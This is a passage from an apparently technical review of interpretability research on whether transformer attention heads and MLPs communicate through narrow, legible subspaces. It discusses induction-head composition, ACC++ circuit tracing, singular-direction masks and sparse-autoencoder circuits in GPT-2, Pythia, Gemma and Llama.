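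DAS often found the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. All of these patches were in the residual stream, so searching there gives less protection than the earlier results suggested. But Liu and Chen built the pathways themselves, so the figures describe how DAS behaves when such pathways exist and don't measure how common they are.

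They also developed a better test. It reruns the patched model while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it had in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test reliably detected pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable in the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

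In GPT-2 small, training DAS with a penalty on abnormal downstream activity reduced the share of its successes on the pronoun task that relied on these out-of-range pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS could not use the directions that carried most of the real signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the out-of-range pathways.

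The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches in any model and task depended on neurons outside their normal range. Among successes through added pathways, the same measure detected 80% to 94% when the pathway was more visible, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its normal range. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss an abnormal route through attention, the kind that matters most for channels between heads.

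Liu and Chen found possible exceptions in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. They excluded the direction that DAS found and the direction of greatest variance in the activations, then ran DAS again. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Pythia-6.9B, the same procedure succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes depended on such neurons. They consider this consistent with a real signal that extends beyond a few main directions.

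## Where communication takes more than a few dimensions

The low-dimensional channels found so far in GPT-2 small carry small amounts of information, such as whether a token is a repeat. A previous-token head has to send a token's identity, which should take more dimensions.

### Key composition without a dominant component

Merullo and colleagues scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 against induction head 5.5, and none stood out. But when Wang scored whole heads, 4.11 ranked first among the heads that write to every induction head's keys. In the ranking by Yamagiwa and colleagues, the strongest key connections also include some to induction heads from 4.11 and from another previous-token head, 5.6.

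A wide channel would produce both results. If two heads share all 64 of their directions with equal gains, the pair's squared composition score is twelve times chance, but each of the writer's components has the same score, so none stands out.

Two other explanations are possible. The channel could be narrow but lie between the singular vectors, where the decomposition would miss it. Or the overlap could have little to do with induction, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found that 4.11 and its neighbour 4.7 have high kernel values with the keys of many later heads. The weights of one pair of heads can't show which explanation is right. It helps to ask what the induction head must do with the signal and what happens when researchers restrict it.

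### Matching a token to itself

The K-composition term in an induction head's attention score, $x_d^T W_{QK} W_{OV}\, y$, compares the current token's stream vector $x_d$ with *y*, the stream vector one position before the source. Olsson and colleagues describe this comparison between tokens as a matrix with positive eigenvalues, which roughly means tokens tend to score highly with themselves. In the ideal case, the product of the two weight matrices is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the term measures how similar the two vectors are. Such a matrix scales every direction equally, so no low-rank matrix approximates it well.

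A head of width 64 can act like the identity in at most 64 dimensions, and fewer might be enough. Suppose the tokens' projections onto the channel are random unit vectors. A matching token has a cosine of 1 with the current one. In a two-dimensional channel, the closest of 1,000 other tokens typically has a cosine above 0.9999, so the head could hardly distinguish it from a match. That cosine falls to about 0.82 in ten dimensions and 0.42 in 50. Real token vectors aren't random, and many contexts contain far fewer than 1,000 different tokens. But the gap between a match and the closest other token keeps growing with the width of the channel, which is a reason to expect training to use most of the available dimensions.

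Research on how induction heads form also suggests that communication can take more than a few dimensions, although its assumptions guarantee part of the result. In the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues, three numbers describe the finished circuit. One of them multiplies an identity matrix that compares the current item with the copied one, so the channel is as wide as the whole item embedding.

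Their proof assumes that rotating all the item embeddings leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The average training step then has no preferred direction, so the learned matrix has to treat all directions alike. The simplified model also merges the query and key matrices into one matrix with no limit on its rank. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* assumes a different symmetry, that consistently relabelling the vocabulary leaves the task unchanged, and also derives identity maps over the whole token subspace. Real text has neither symmetry, since some tokens are far more common than others. A language model could therefore learn a match that uses fewer dimensions and works well on common tokens.

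The experiments with less artificial models are better evidence. Muşat and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer on 32 tokens, and its second layer learned to match each token with its own copy. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a similar model to copy repeated sequences from a vocabulary of 64 tokens. At around 2,000 training steps, it abruptly learned to copy sequences that were longer than those in training and had different token frequencies. At the same time, large values appeared along the diagonal of the product of the second head's QK matrix and the first head's OV matrix, so the product resembled a noisy identity matrix.

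### Fifty shared dimensions

Song and colleagues then restricted the channel in pretrained models. They ranked heads by their attention on repeated random tokens and screened them further by their weights, which left an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads. In GPT-2, they stacked the induction heads' QK matrices and took the 50 leading singular vectors on the key side. They called the span of these vectors the bridge subspace.

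They restricted the keys of a quarter of the model's heads to this subspace. The model could still predict repeated sequences, with a mild loss of accuracy. When they instead removed the subspace and kept the other 718 dimensions, accuracy fell heavily. They found the same pattern in larger models, using a subspace with one twentieth of the stream's dimensions.

This experiment supports the idea that heads communicate through a limited subspace, but not that the subspace has only a few dimensions. Fifty dimensions are 78% of the width of a GPT-2 head. In Llama-3-8B, one twentieth of the stream is about 205 dimensions. A single head can read only 128, so the Llama result places no limit on any one pair of heads. The experiment does limit the heads as a group. Seven GPT-2 heads with separate key subspaces could read up to 448 dimensions, but 50 were nearly enough for all of them. Song and colleagues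 chose the rank in advance, so an even smaller subspace might have worked.

A second experiment suggests that the induction heads read the signal in roughly the same way. Swapping QK matrices between these heads changed the probability of the correct token only mildly, while replacing them with QK matrices from other heads reduced it significantly. The results were similar for three other tasks, including IOI and sorting objects into categories. This is some of the best evidence for the reuse claim, because the directions came from the weights and worked on several tasks.

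GPT-2 may also have a way to perform induction with a smaller message. Olsson and colleagues describe a variant in which an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position. The induction head then uses that position, shifted forward by one, in its query (Q-composition). A position could plausibly take fewer dimensions than a token's identity.

Even so, the link between previous-token and induction heads is probably a counterexample to the narrowness claim for individual pairs. Patching *k* dimensions of the signal from 4.11 to 5.5 and plotting *F*(*k*) would test this directly. Fifty dimensions are only 6.5% of the stream, but the architecture already limits any GPT-2 head to 8.3%. A defender can reply that large messages were always likely to need more room, but allowing 50 dimensions makes the narrowness claim only slightly stronger than the architectural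 limit. The legibility claim is unaffected, since a token's identity is still easy to describe.

### Several heads with one behaviour

Counting dimensions head by head can also miss a wide message that several heads share. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for such cases in their four-layer model, which has a 768-dimensional stream and six heads of width 128 in each layer. They decomposed the model into rank-one pieces and used an auxiliary network to predict how important each piece is at each token. Training weakened or removed the pieces predicted to be unimportant, in random and deliberately damaging combinations, and penalised any change in the model's output. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position.

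Head 1.1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer do something similar to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, each spread over several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

The query and key interact through only one direction each, and these directions carry almost no information. The query piece matters at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%, so both act almost like constants. The rotary encoding makes their interaction strongest at short distances, which is enough to direct attention to recent tokens regardless of what they are.

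The information that the heads move takes up more dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that these heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which real activations vary more. The overlap was close to that of random subspaces, if anything slightly lower for reading and slightly higher for writing. Heads 1.0 and 1.2 overlapped with head 1.1's reading subspace about as much as chance predicts, and the others overlapped with it much less.

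Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream overlap somewhat, with an average unweighted Projection Kernel of 21, one sixth of the maximum. But five such subspaces, one for each head that seems to be involved, would together span 640 dimensions, which is an upper limit on how many the message uses. Still, heads that mostly read different information can together pass on more about the previous token than any one of them could alone.

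In a second behaviour, a few pieces also determine where attention goes, while more pieces carry the information. The same query piece interacts with another key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words, and together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues list 17 value pieces as most strongly associated with that key piece, so the information that moves could occupy 17 or more dimensions.

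These results mainly concern how narrow communication is. They suggest that one behaviour can use several channels whose dimensions add up, so a small number of dimensions for each pair of components doesn't imply a small message. Every piece is a one-dimensional channel and few pieces matter at any position, but this is evidence of sparsity rather than low rank. A stronger defence of narrow communication is that the overlap effects are weak and don't show what any later component reads.

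### MLP layers

Nearly all the evidence for narrow channels concerns attention heads. A channel between two MLP neurons is one-dimensional by construction, so its narrowness does not support the hypothesis.

A whole MLP layer is more informative to examine than a single neuron. Together, the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small can read from and write to all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so the matrix that connects one MLP layer's output to a later layer's input generally has rank 768.

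Only about one neuron pair in 7,900 in Wang's census is closely aligned. Most of the others are aligned at close to chance level, but their contributions add up. A neuron's squared cosines with the 3,072 neurons of one earlier layer average 1/768, so they total 4. A strongly aligned neuron, with a cosine of 0.5, adds only 0.25 to that total. If all the neurons in the earlier layer varied independently and by equal amounts, the aligned one would account for about 6% of the variance that the later neuron received from that layer.

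If only a few neurons are active at a time, the aligned neuron could supply much more of the input. So whether a neuron gets its input from a few others or from hundreds depends on how sparse the layer's activity is, which the weights don't show. Wang acknowledges that the interventions don't test most of the map's neuron-level structure.

Another reason results for attention don't carry over to MLPs is that each neuron applies a nonlinear function. With its attention weights fixed, a head is linear, so the SVD of its OV matrix describes exactly what it passes on, whereas no fixed matrix does this for an MLP. A small input from a direction that usually matters little can have a large effect if it pushes a neuron past its activation threshold.

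Training experiments also suggest that MLP layers need more dimensions than attention layers. *Scalable Efficient Training of Large Language Models with Low-dimensional Projected Attention* (2024) examines models whose weight matrices map their input into a low-dimensional space and then back out. This substantially harms MLP layers but does little harm to attention layers, where it can even help. The paper attributes the difference to the MLP's reliance on a high-dimensional space between its two matrices. The result shows that attention layers can be trained to work with few dimensions, but it doesn't measure how many they use in an ordinary model.

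Merullo and colleagues tested the hypothesis for attention heads. MLPs make up half of a transformer's layers, and attention heads read MLP outputs, so a claim limited to channels between heads leaves out much of the communication through the residual stream. Whether MLP layers communicate through small subspaces is an open question.

### Whether the small terms are only noise

Describing a head by a few directions discards the rest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how much is lost in a model where the approximation is almost perfect. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

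In the part of the attention computation that compares tokens, the largest singular value was about 7,800 and the second about 13. The query side of the largest component was nearly constant, while the key side increased with the size of the number, so the head attends more to larger numbers. When Gross and colleagues deleted a separate part of the attention computation that depended on position, the average accuracy was 99.93%.

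They then tried to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Researchers can shorten the proof by relying on the parts of the model they understand and assuming that the rest takes whatever values would lower accuracy most.

| How the proof treats the model | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|
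| Checks every input | 99.9% |
| Uses the full attention matrix in a much shorter proof | 70.2% |
| Keeps the rank-one term and bounds the rest carefully | 67.5% |
| Keeps the rank-one term and bounds the rest by singular values alone | 28.4% |

The third row shows that a rank-one description can be almost as useful as the full matrix if the researcher knows enough about the remainder. The last row shows how much weaker the guarantee is without that knowledge, although the model itself is equally accurate in every row.

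The gap arises because the total of many small errors depends on their signs. Suppose a description keeps one term and discards 63 others, each 1% as large. The discarded terms typically add up to about 8% of the kept term if their signs are random, but to 63% if they all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case errors grow quickly as they pass through several components, even when the actual noise is small.

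This toy model mostly supports the narrowness claim. Its attention is close to rank one, and the small terms do little harm in practice. A defender of the claim can add that it concerns what components normally exchange, not the worst combination of errors that a proof has to allow for.

In language models, though, the discarded part also carries some of the signal. Keeping only one component in each of GPT-2 small's inhibition heads removed more than half of the heads' effect. Similarly, when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the rank-one pieces with an importance above zero at each position, the loss of the model they studied rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only about 12% of its training compute.

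Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps of optimisation, the model still produced partly sensible text. After 160 steps, its predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. They argue that a good description needn't survive every such attack. But an experiment still has to patch the remainder as a whole before dismissing it, because pieces that seem dispensable one at a time can matter in combination.

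### How much of the stream an attention layer writes to

All the heads in a layer can be measured together by the dimension of their summed output. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, did this for GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They collected 10 million activation vectors of each type, subtracted the average, and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$. Their effective rank is

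$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the stream's width, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the stream itself.

This measure gives weak directions much more weight than the participation ratio does. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1 has a participation ratio of 2.6 but an effective rank of 53. The two measures can't be compared directly, and an effective rank of 60% doesn't mean the other 40% of dimensions are empty.

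The effective rank also has to be compared with a random baseline. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has an effective rank of about 80% of its width. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix that combines the heads' outputs is square, while an MLP's output matrix has 3.5 inputs for every output. For a random matrix of that shape, the figure is about 96%. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the architecture alone would therefore account for about half of the 30-point gap between attention and MLP outputs. The rest must come from training or from the inputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute much of the low effective rank of attention outputs to the output matrix, and suggest that the heads' writing subspaces overlap. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, writing subspaces overlap slightly more than random ones, which would fit this.

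A second measurement is closer to a causal test. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang, Ge and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of each output and measured how much less damage this did than deleting the whole output. Avoiding 99% of that damage took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. Attention outputs need a smaller share of the dimensions, but 39.1% of 4,096 is still about 1,600.

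If the layer needed all 1,600 dimensions, its 32 heads would each have to write to at least 50 on average. The true number could be lower, because Wang, Ge and colleagues ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, and selecting them by their effect might require fewer. Even an average of 50 would be compatible with narrow channels between pairs, since a head can send a few dimensions to each of many readers. But it would mean a typical head sends far more than the one- or two-dimensional signals found in the IOI circuit.

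## What small channels change in the reading of circuits

A head that uses dozens of dimensions across many kinds of text may use only one or two on a given prompt. In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues drew for GPT-2 small, the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 means only that changing the first head affects the second. If the part of the first head's output that affects the second on a prompt lies along one direction, a researcher can label the edge with that direction, find other text in which it is active, and try to describe it in words.

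### Four steps from an edge to a signal

ACC++, the successor to Franco and Crovella's tracing method, builds circuits of this kind. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, apply it to one act of attention at a time:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, where the head attends strongly from the destination to the source. On IOI prompts, "strongly" means at least 2.5 times an even share of the attention.
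2. Write the destination's stream vector as the sum of what all earlier components added there.
3. Project each of those outputs onto each query-side singular vector of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them from the top down until the weight falls below the threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

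If component *c* wrote $o_c$ at the destination, its candidate for direction *k* adds

$$\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot o_c)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

to the score of each source token *j*. The ranking uses a technique called integrated gradients. It raises all the head's scores together from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way. The search on the key side works in the same way, except that it removes a component's output along the chosen direction at every source position, since all of them compete for attention.

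Working with the attention weight itself avoids a fault in the earlier method, relative attention, which can give a candidate much of the credit even when removing it barely changes the weight. Suppose a head's scaled scores are 6 for "Mary", 5 for "John" and −10 for "store", and one candidate supplies −8 of the −10. Relative attention compares the score for "Mary" with the average of the other two, so it attributes 4 of the 8.5-point difference to this candidate. But removing the candidate leaves the attention to "Mary" at 73%, because "store" gets almost no attention either way.

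To build a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly raise the answer's logit, explains where the attention heads among them attended, and repeats this for each head that supplied a signal. On IOI prompts, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 with the earlier method to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 354 to 147 in Pythia-160M. Some of this reduction comes from ACC++ stopping before the attention falls to an even share.

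Most signals used a single singular direction, but this was counted one prompt at a time, so it is evidence of sparsity rather than of narrow channels. The signals do affect the task. Removing them changed IOI performance more than removing random ones did, even though the altered residual stream vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.

For models with rotary position encoding, ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors instead of the QK matrix, so one SVD per head is enough. The drawback is that a singular direction then corresponds to a different direction of the residual stream at each position, so a one-dimensional signal in Pythia or Gemma is not a single fixed direction in the stream.

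An ACC++ circuit also covers only where heads attend. For example, duplicate-token head 3.0 passes a mark to inhibition head 7.9, which then moves it, but the circuit would include this link only if the mark also changed where 7.9 attends. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a channel that also covers what a head moves. It treats information as passing between two tokens when they activate a pair of singular vectors of the QK matrix and an input direction of the OV matrix.

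### The same head with different signals

Franco and colleagues used the labelled edges to test whether a model solves every IOI prompt the same way. They traced 3,000 prompts, covering 15 wordings with both orders of the two names, and grouped circuits that shared many edges and directions. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by wording, and Gemma-2 2B's followed neither pattern consistently.

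Head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but the signals that enter its queries in one group have a negative cosine similarity with those in the other. The researchers interpret this as two mechanisms for finding the name. Part of the difference could instead come from a single channel whose signal changes sign. Component 8.6.2 sends a number whose sign depends on which name the model has to avoid, and a change of sign alone would make the cosine negative. The sign change can't explain why the circuits form two groups, because the grouping ignores signs, so some of the edges or directions must also differ.

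The automatic labels suggest how. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the label describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". This agrees with experiments by Merullo and colleagues, which implied that the stream at each name holds some information about the names' order. The position signal probably also has uses outside IOI prompts, because the passages that activate head 8.6's signal most strongly include code and mathematics in which *y* follows *x*, or item 2 follows item 1. When the right answer is the first name, the labels are vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

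Similar differences appear between languages. Franco and colleagues traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model, and Gemma-2 2B. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, but the signals were often specific to one language, so a circuit diagram of the components alone would not have shown these differences. The circuits grouped by language in Gemma-2 2B, and by name order and then language in mGPT. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the correlation between circuit distance and a measure of the languages' family relationship was 0.88, but this is weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs.

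### Learning which directions a task needs

Instead of tracing signals from one component to the next, one can ask which directions inside each component a task requires. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi split every QK, OV and MLP matrix of GPT-2 small into singular directions and gave each direction a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. They then trained the weights to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_m(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

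The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from the original ones, and the second penalises every direction that stays in use. When a weight in an OV or MLP matrix falls, values from a corrupted prompt replace the missing part, but in a QK matrix nothing replaces it.

They trained separate masks for IOI, choosing a later year ("The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13"), and choosing a pronoun ("So David is a really great friend, isn't"). Exact match is the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same prediction.

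| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7%, about 3,200 | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8%, about 1,800 | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2%, about 1,200 | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

The paper gives a sparsity of 98.7% for IOI, but that figure includes directions that the width of the heads already rules out. GPT-2 small's matrices have about 37,000 usable directions, and 3,200 of them is still far too many to examine by hand. The low match for years is less worrying than it looks, because many years are correct answers.

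Within name mover 9.6, they found directions with distinct roles. The strongest singular direction picks out the first token of the text, the 7th separates names and objects from verbs, and the 28th responds to names, more strongly at their first mention. They describe these as independent computations in one head, but all three directions feed a single softmax, so the directions could also be parts of one computation that decides which name to attend to. Some other roles are less convincing. One direction in head 10.0 favours the right answer in 54% to 59% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names.

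Ahmad, Joshi and Modi ran a causal test on the pronoun task by setting each OV direction linked to gendered words to its average value on prompts of the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he". To change all of them, they had to make the edit five times as strong. An edit that strong takes the activations far outside their normal range and may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

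### Whether a small signal is easy to understand

Even a single direction with an easily described effect on the output can be mislabeled. In the pronoun experiment, the strongest OV direction of head 11.7 raises the logits of "herself", "her" and "She", which would suggest a feminine signal. But its average activation was 0.77 on prompts about women and 0.76 on prompts about men, so it carries almost no information about gender on this task.

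ACC++ avoids this mistake by labeling each signal from the text that activates it. Franco and colleagues searched 10,000 documents for the pairs of tokens that most strongly matched each signal. They gave the top 40 passages to a language model, which wrote a short description. A second model received 20 of those passages mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the top passages significantly more often than the random ones, after a correction for testing thousands of signals.

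| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge | Median share of top passages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 70% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 60% | 80% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Sparse autoencoder features scored 76% in the earlier study from which the researchers adapted the procedure.

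Passing the test shows only that a description is related to the signal. In a typical layer of GPT-2 small, a description passes if the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top passages, even if it also accepts 10 of the 20 random ones (*p* = 0.02). The medians in the table imply that the judge accepted roughly 45% of random passages for a typical signal in GPT-2 small, and roughly 60% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues say that the criterion is meant to separate signal from noise and doesn't fully measure the quality of a description.

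The test is also too easy, because the 20 top passages that the judge saw were among the 40 used to write the description. A description that fitted only those passages would do well. But the legibility claim requires that a person be able to predict the signal on new text and the effect of setting it by hand. The procedure checks neither, and passages that activate a signal very strongly may be unlike the IOI prompt on which the signal mattered.

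A signal that fails the test may still be meaningful, since a better model might have described it. The describing model had instructions to decline unless it was more than 90% certain, but it declined for fewer than 1% of signals, so it was probably bad at judging its own descriptions. The researchers used a stronger model to label the detailed circuit diagrams, including the one with Jack and Kelly, so the 63% doesn't measure how reliable those labels are.

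These figures also don't show that small signals are easier to understand than large ones. Testing that would require comparing the signals with random directions in the same heads, or comparing signals that use one singular direction with signals that use several. The drop from 63% to 31% is a reason for caution about larger models, but Gemma-2 2B also differs from GPT-2 small in architecture and training, so size may not be the cause.

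### Several circuits for one task

A label on an edge is useful only if the model relies on that edge. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a task has no single circuit to label. They searched GPT-2 small for sets of edges that could solve IOI with every other edge set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing edges from earlier results. Two of the circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. The model answered every prompt correctly with either circuit. Across 20 searches, 11 edges appeared every time.

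A control experiment by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that many mechanisms for the task are active at once in the normal model. When they deleted the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though the remaining edges included 93% of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes. Either way, the second circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that it can do the task inside the full model.

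The smallest circuit they found suggests how a circuit can succeed at a task without working the way the full model does. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It gets 86.7% of prompts right, yet head 10.7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the logit of the right answer. The circuit gives the head's queries and keys no input, so the head must attend to every position equally. If it lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, it will lower "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. The circuit would then be solving the task by counting names, which is not what this head does in the full model.

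A loose criterion also makes it easier to find different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran another search method repeatedly. When they required only that a circuit give the right name, 35 of the 644 edges used in any run appeared in every run, compared with 226 of 787 when they required a match to the model's whole output distribution.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed with token frequency, but each also worked on tokens from the other frequency groups. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

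Transfer tests like this would help interpret the two groups of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the ACC++ study found different circuits for different prompts without testing whether they were interchangeable. Circuits can also transfer in only one direction. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on three-operand problems also handled two-operand ones, but the circuit found on two-operand problems didn't handle three.

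ACC++ avoids one source of this ambiguity because it divides up the attention the model actually computed, without a random search, so the same prompt and threshold always give the same circuit. It also never runs the circuit on its own, so a shortcut that works only in isolation can't make the circuit look successful. But the circuit still depends on the directions ACC++ uses to split each signal.

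### Whether singular vectors are the right directions

In earlier work, Franco and colleagues gave a reason to expect singular vectors to line up with the features a head uses, but the match can be poor when features overlap or when a head responds to several equally strongly.

Suppose a head responds equally strongly to two features, one for a repeated name and one for an item in a list, which lie along $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A repeated name then activates both singular directions, so ACC++ could report two signals where the model has one feature. The passages that activate $u_1$ would include both repeated names and lists, so the description of $u_1$ would be vague or wrong. The channel would still be two-dimensional. The poor labels would result from the choice of axes, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would fix them.

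Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful units. Their masks can turn a direction up or down but can't rotate it, so a mask has to keep two directions to preserve a feature that lies between them. They suggest letting the directions shift slightly during training.

Different methods for choosing directions can give different meanings for the same data. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) compares the SVD with a sparse autoencoder on a collection of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For a safety dataset in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the SVD produced only one direction with a valid interpretation, "online", while the autoencoder produced four: "disruption", "grooming", "hacking" and "explosives". Both sets had consistent meanings, but the autoencoder's were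 closer to the subject of the data. A consistent description of a direction therefore isn't enough to establish that the direction is the right one. The experiment used steering vectors rather than a head's weights, so it doesn't show that singular vectors of QK matrices are a poor choice.

### Circuits built from learned features

Sparse autoencoders represent each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers who build circuits from these features therefore assume that communication is sparse, but not that it is low-rank.

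Learned features are better suited to wide channels than the singular basis is. For example, a previous-token head could pass on a different, easily named feature for each token. In the singular basis, the same token might be spread over dozens of directions, none with a clear meaning.

For small channels, the advantage can reverse. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested sparse autoencoders on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They compared the learned features with directions computed from the known names and positions in each prompt. The autoencoders found interpretable features but gave less control over the model's answers than the computed directions did. They also tended to split a property with two values into many more than two features, most of them hard to interpret. The order of the names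 is a property with two values, and the inhibition heads can signal it with a single number. When two relevant properties had even slightly different magnitudes, the autoencoders often learned only the larger one.

Attribution graphs extend the feature approach to whole computations. They trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt, using a replacement model whose learned features stand in for the original MLPs. The original version of the method takes the attention weights from the real model as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

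| Approach | Unit of description | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC++ | One component's output along a singular direction of the reader | Which signals made a head attend to a token | What the head then moves, and what caused an MLP to write a signal |
| Masks over singular directions | A direction inside a head or MLP | Which parts of each component a task needs | Which component sent the signal |
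| Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs | A learned feature | Messages drawn from a large vocabulary, and steps inside MLPs | Anything the learned features fail to reproduce, and the causes of attention if the graph holds it fixed |

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2 2B. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had used attribution graphs to study this prompt in a different language model and found an intermediate step through "Texas". In the ACC++ circuit, MLP 17 writes a signal at "is" that directs head 18.5 toward geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The circuit identifies the specific heads and MLPs involved, which the attribution graph did not, but it has no separate step for "Texas". Gemma may not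 take that step, or it may take it inside an MLP, where ACC++ can't trace the signal back.
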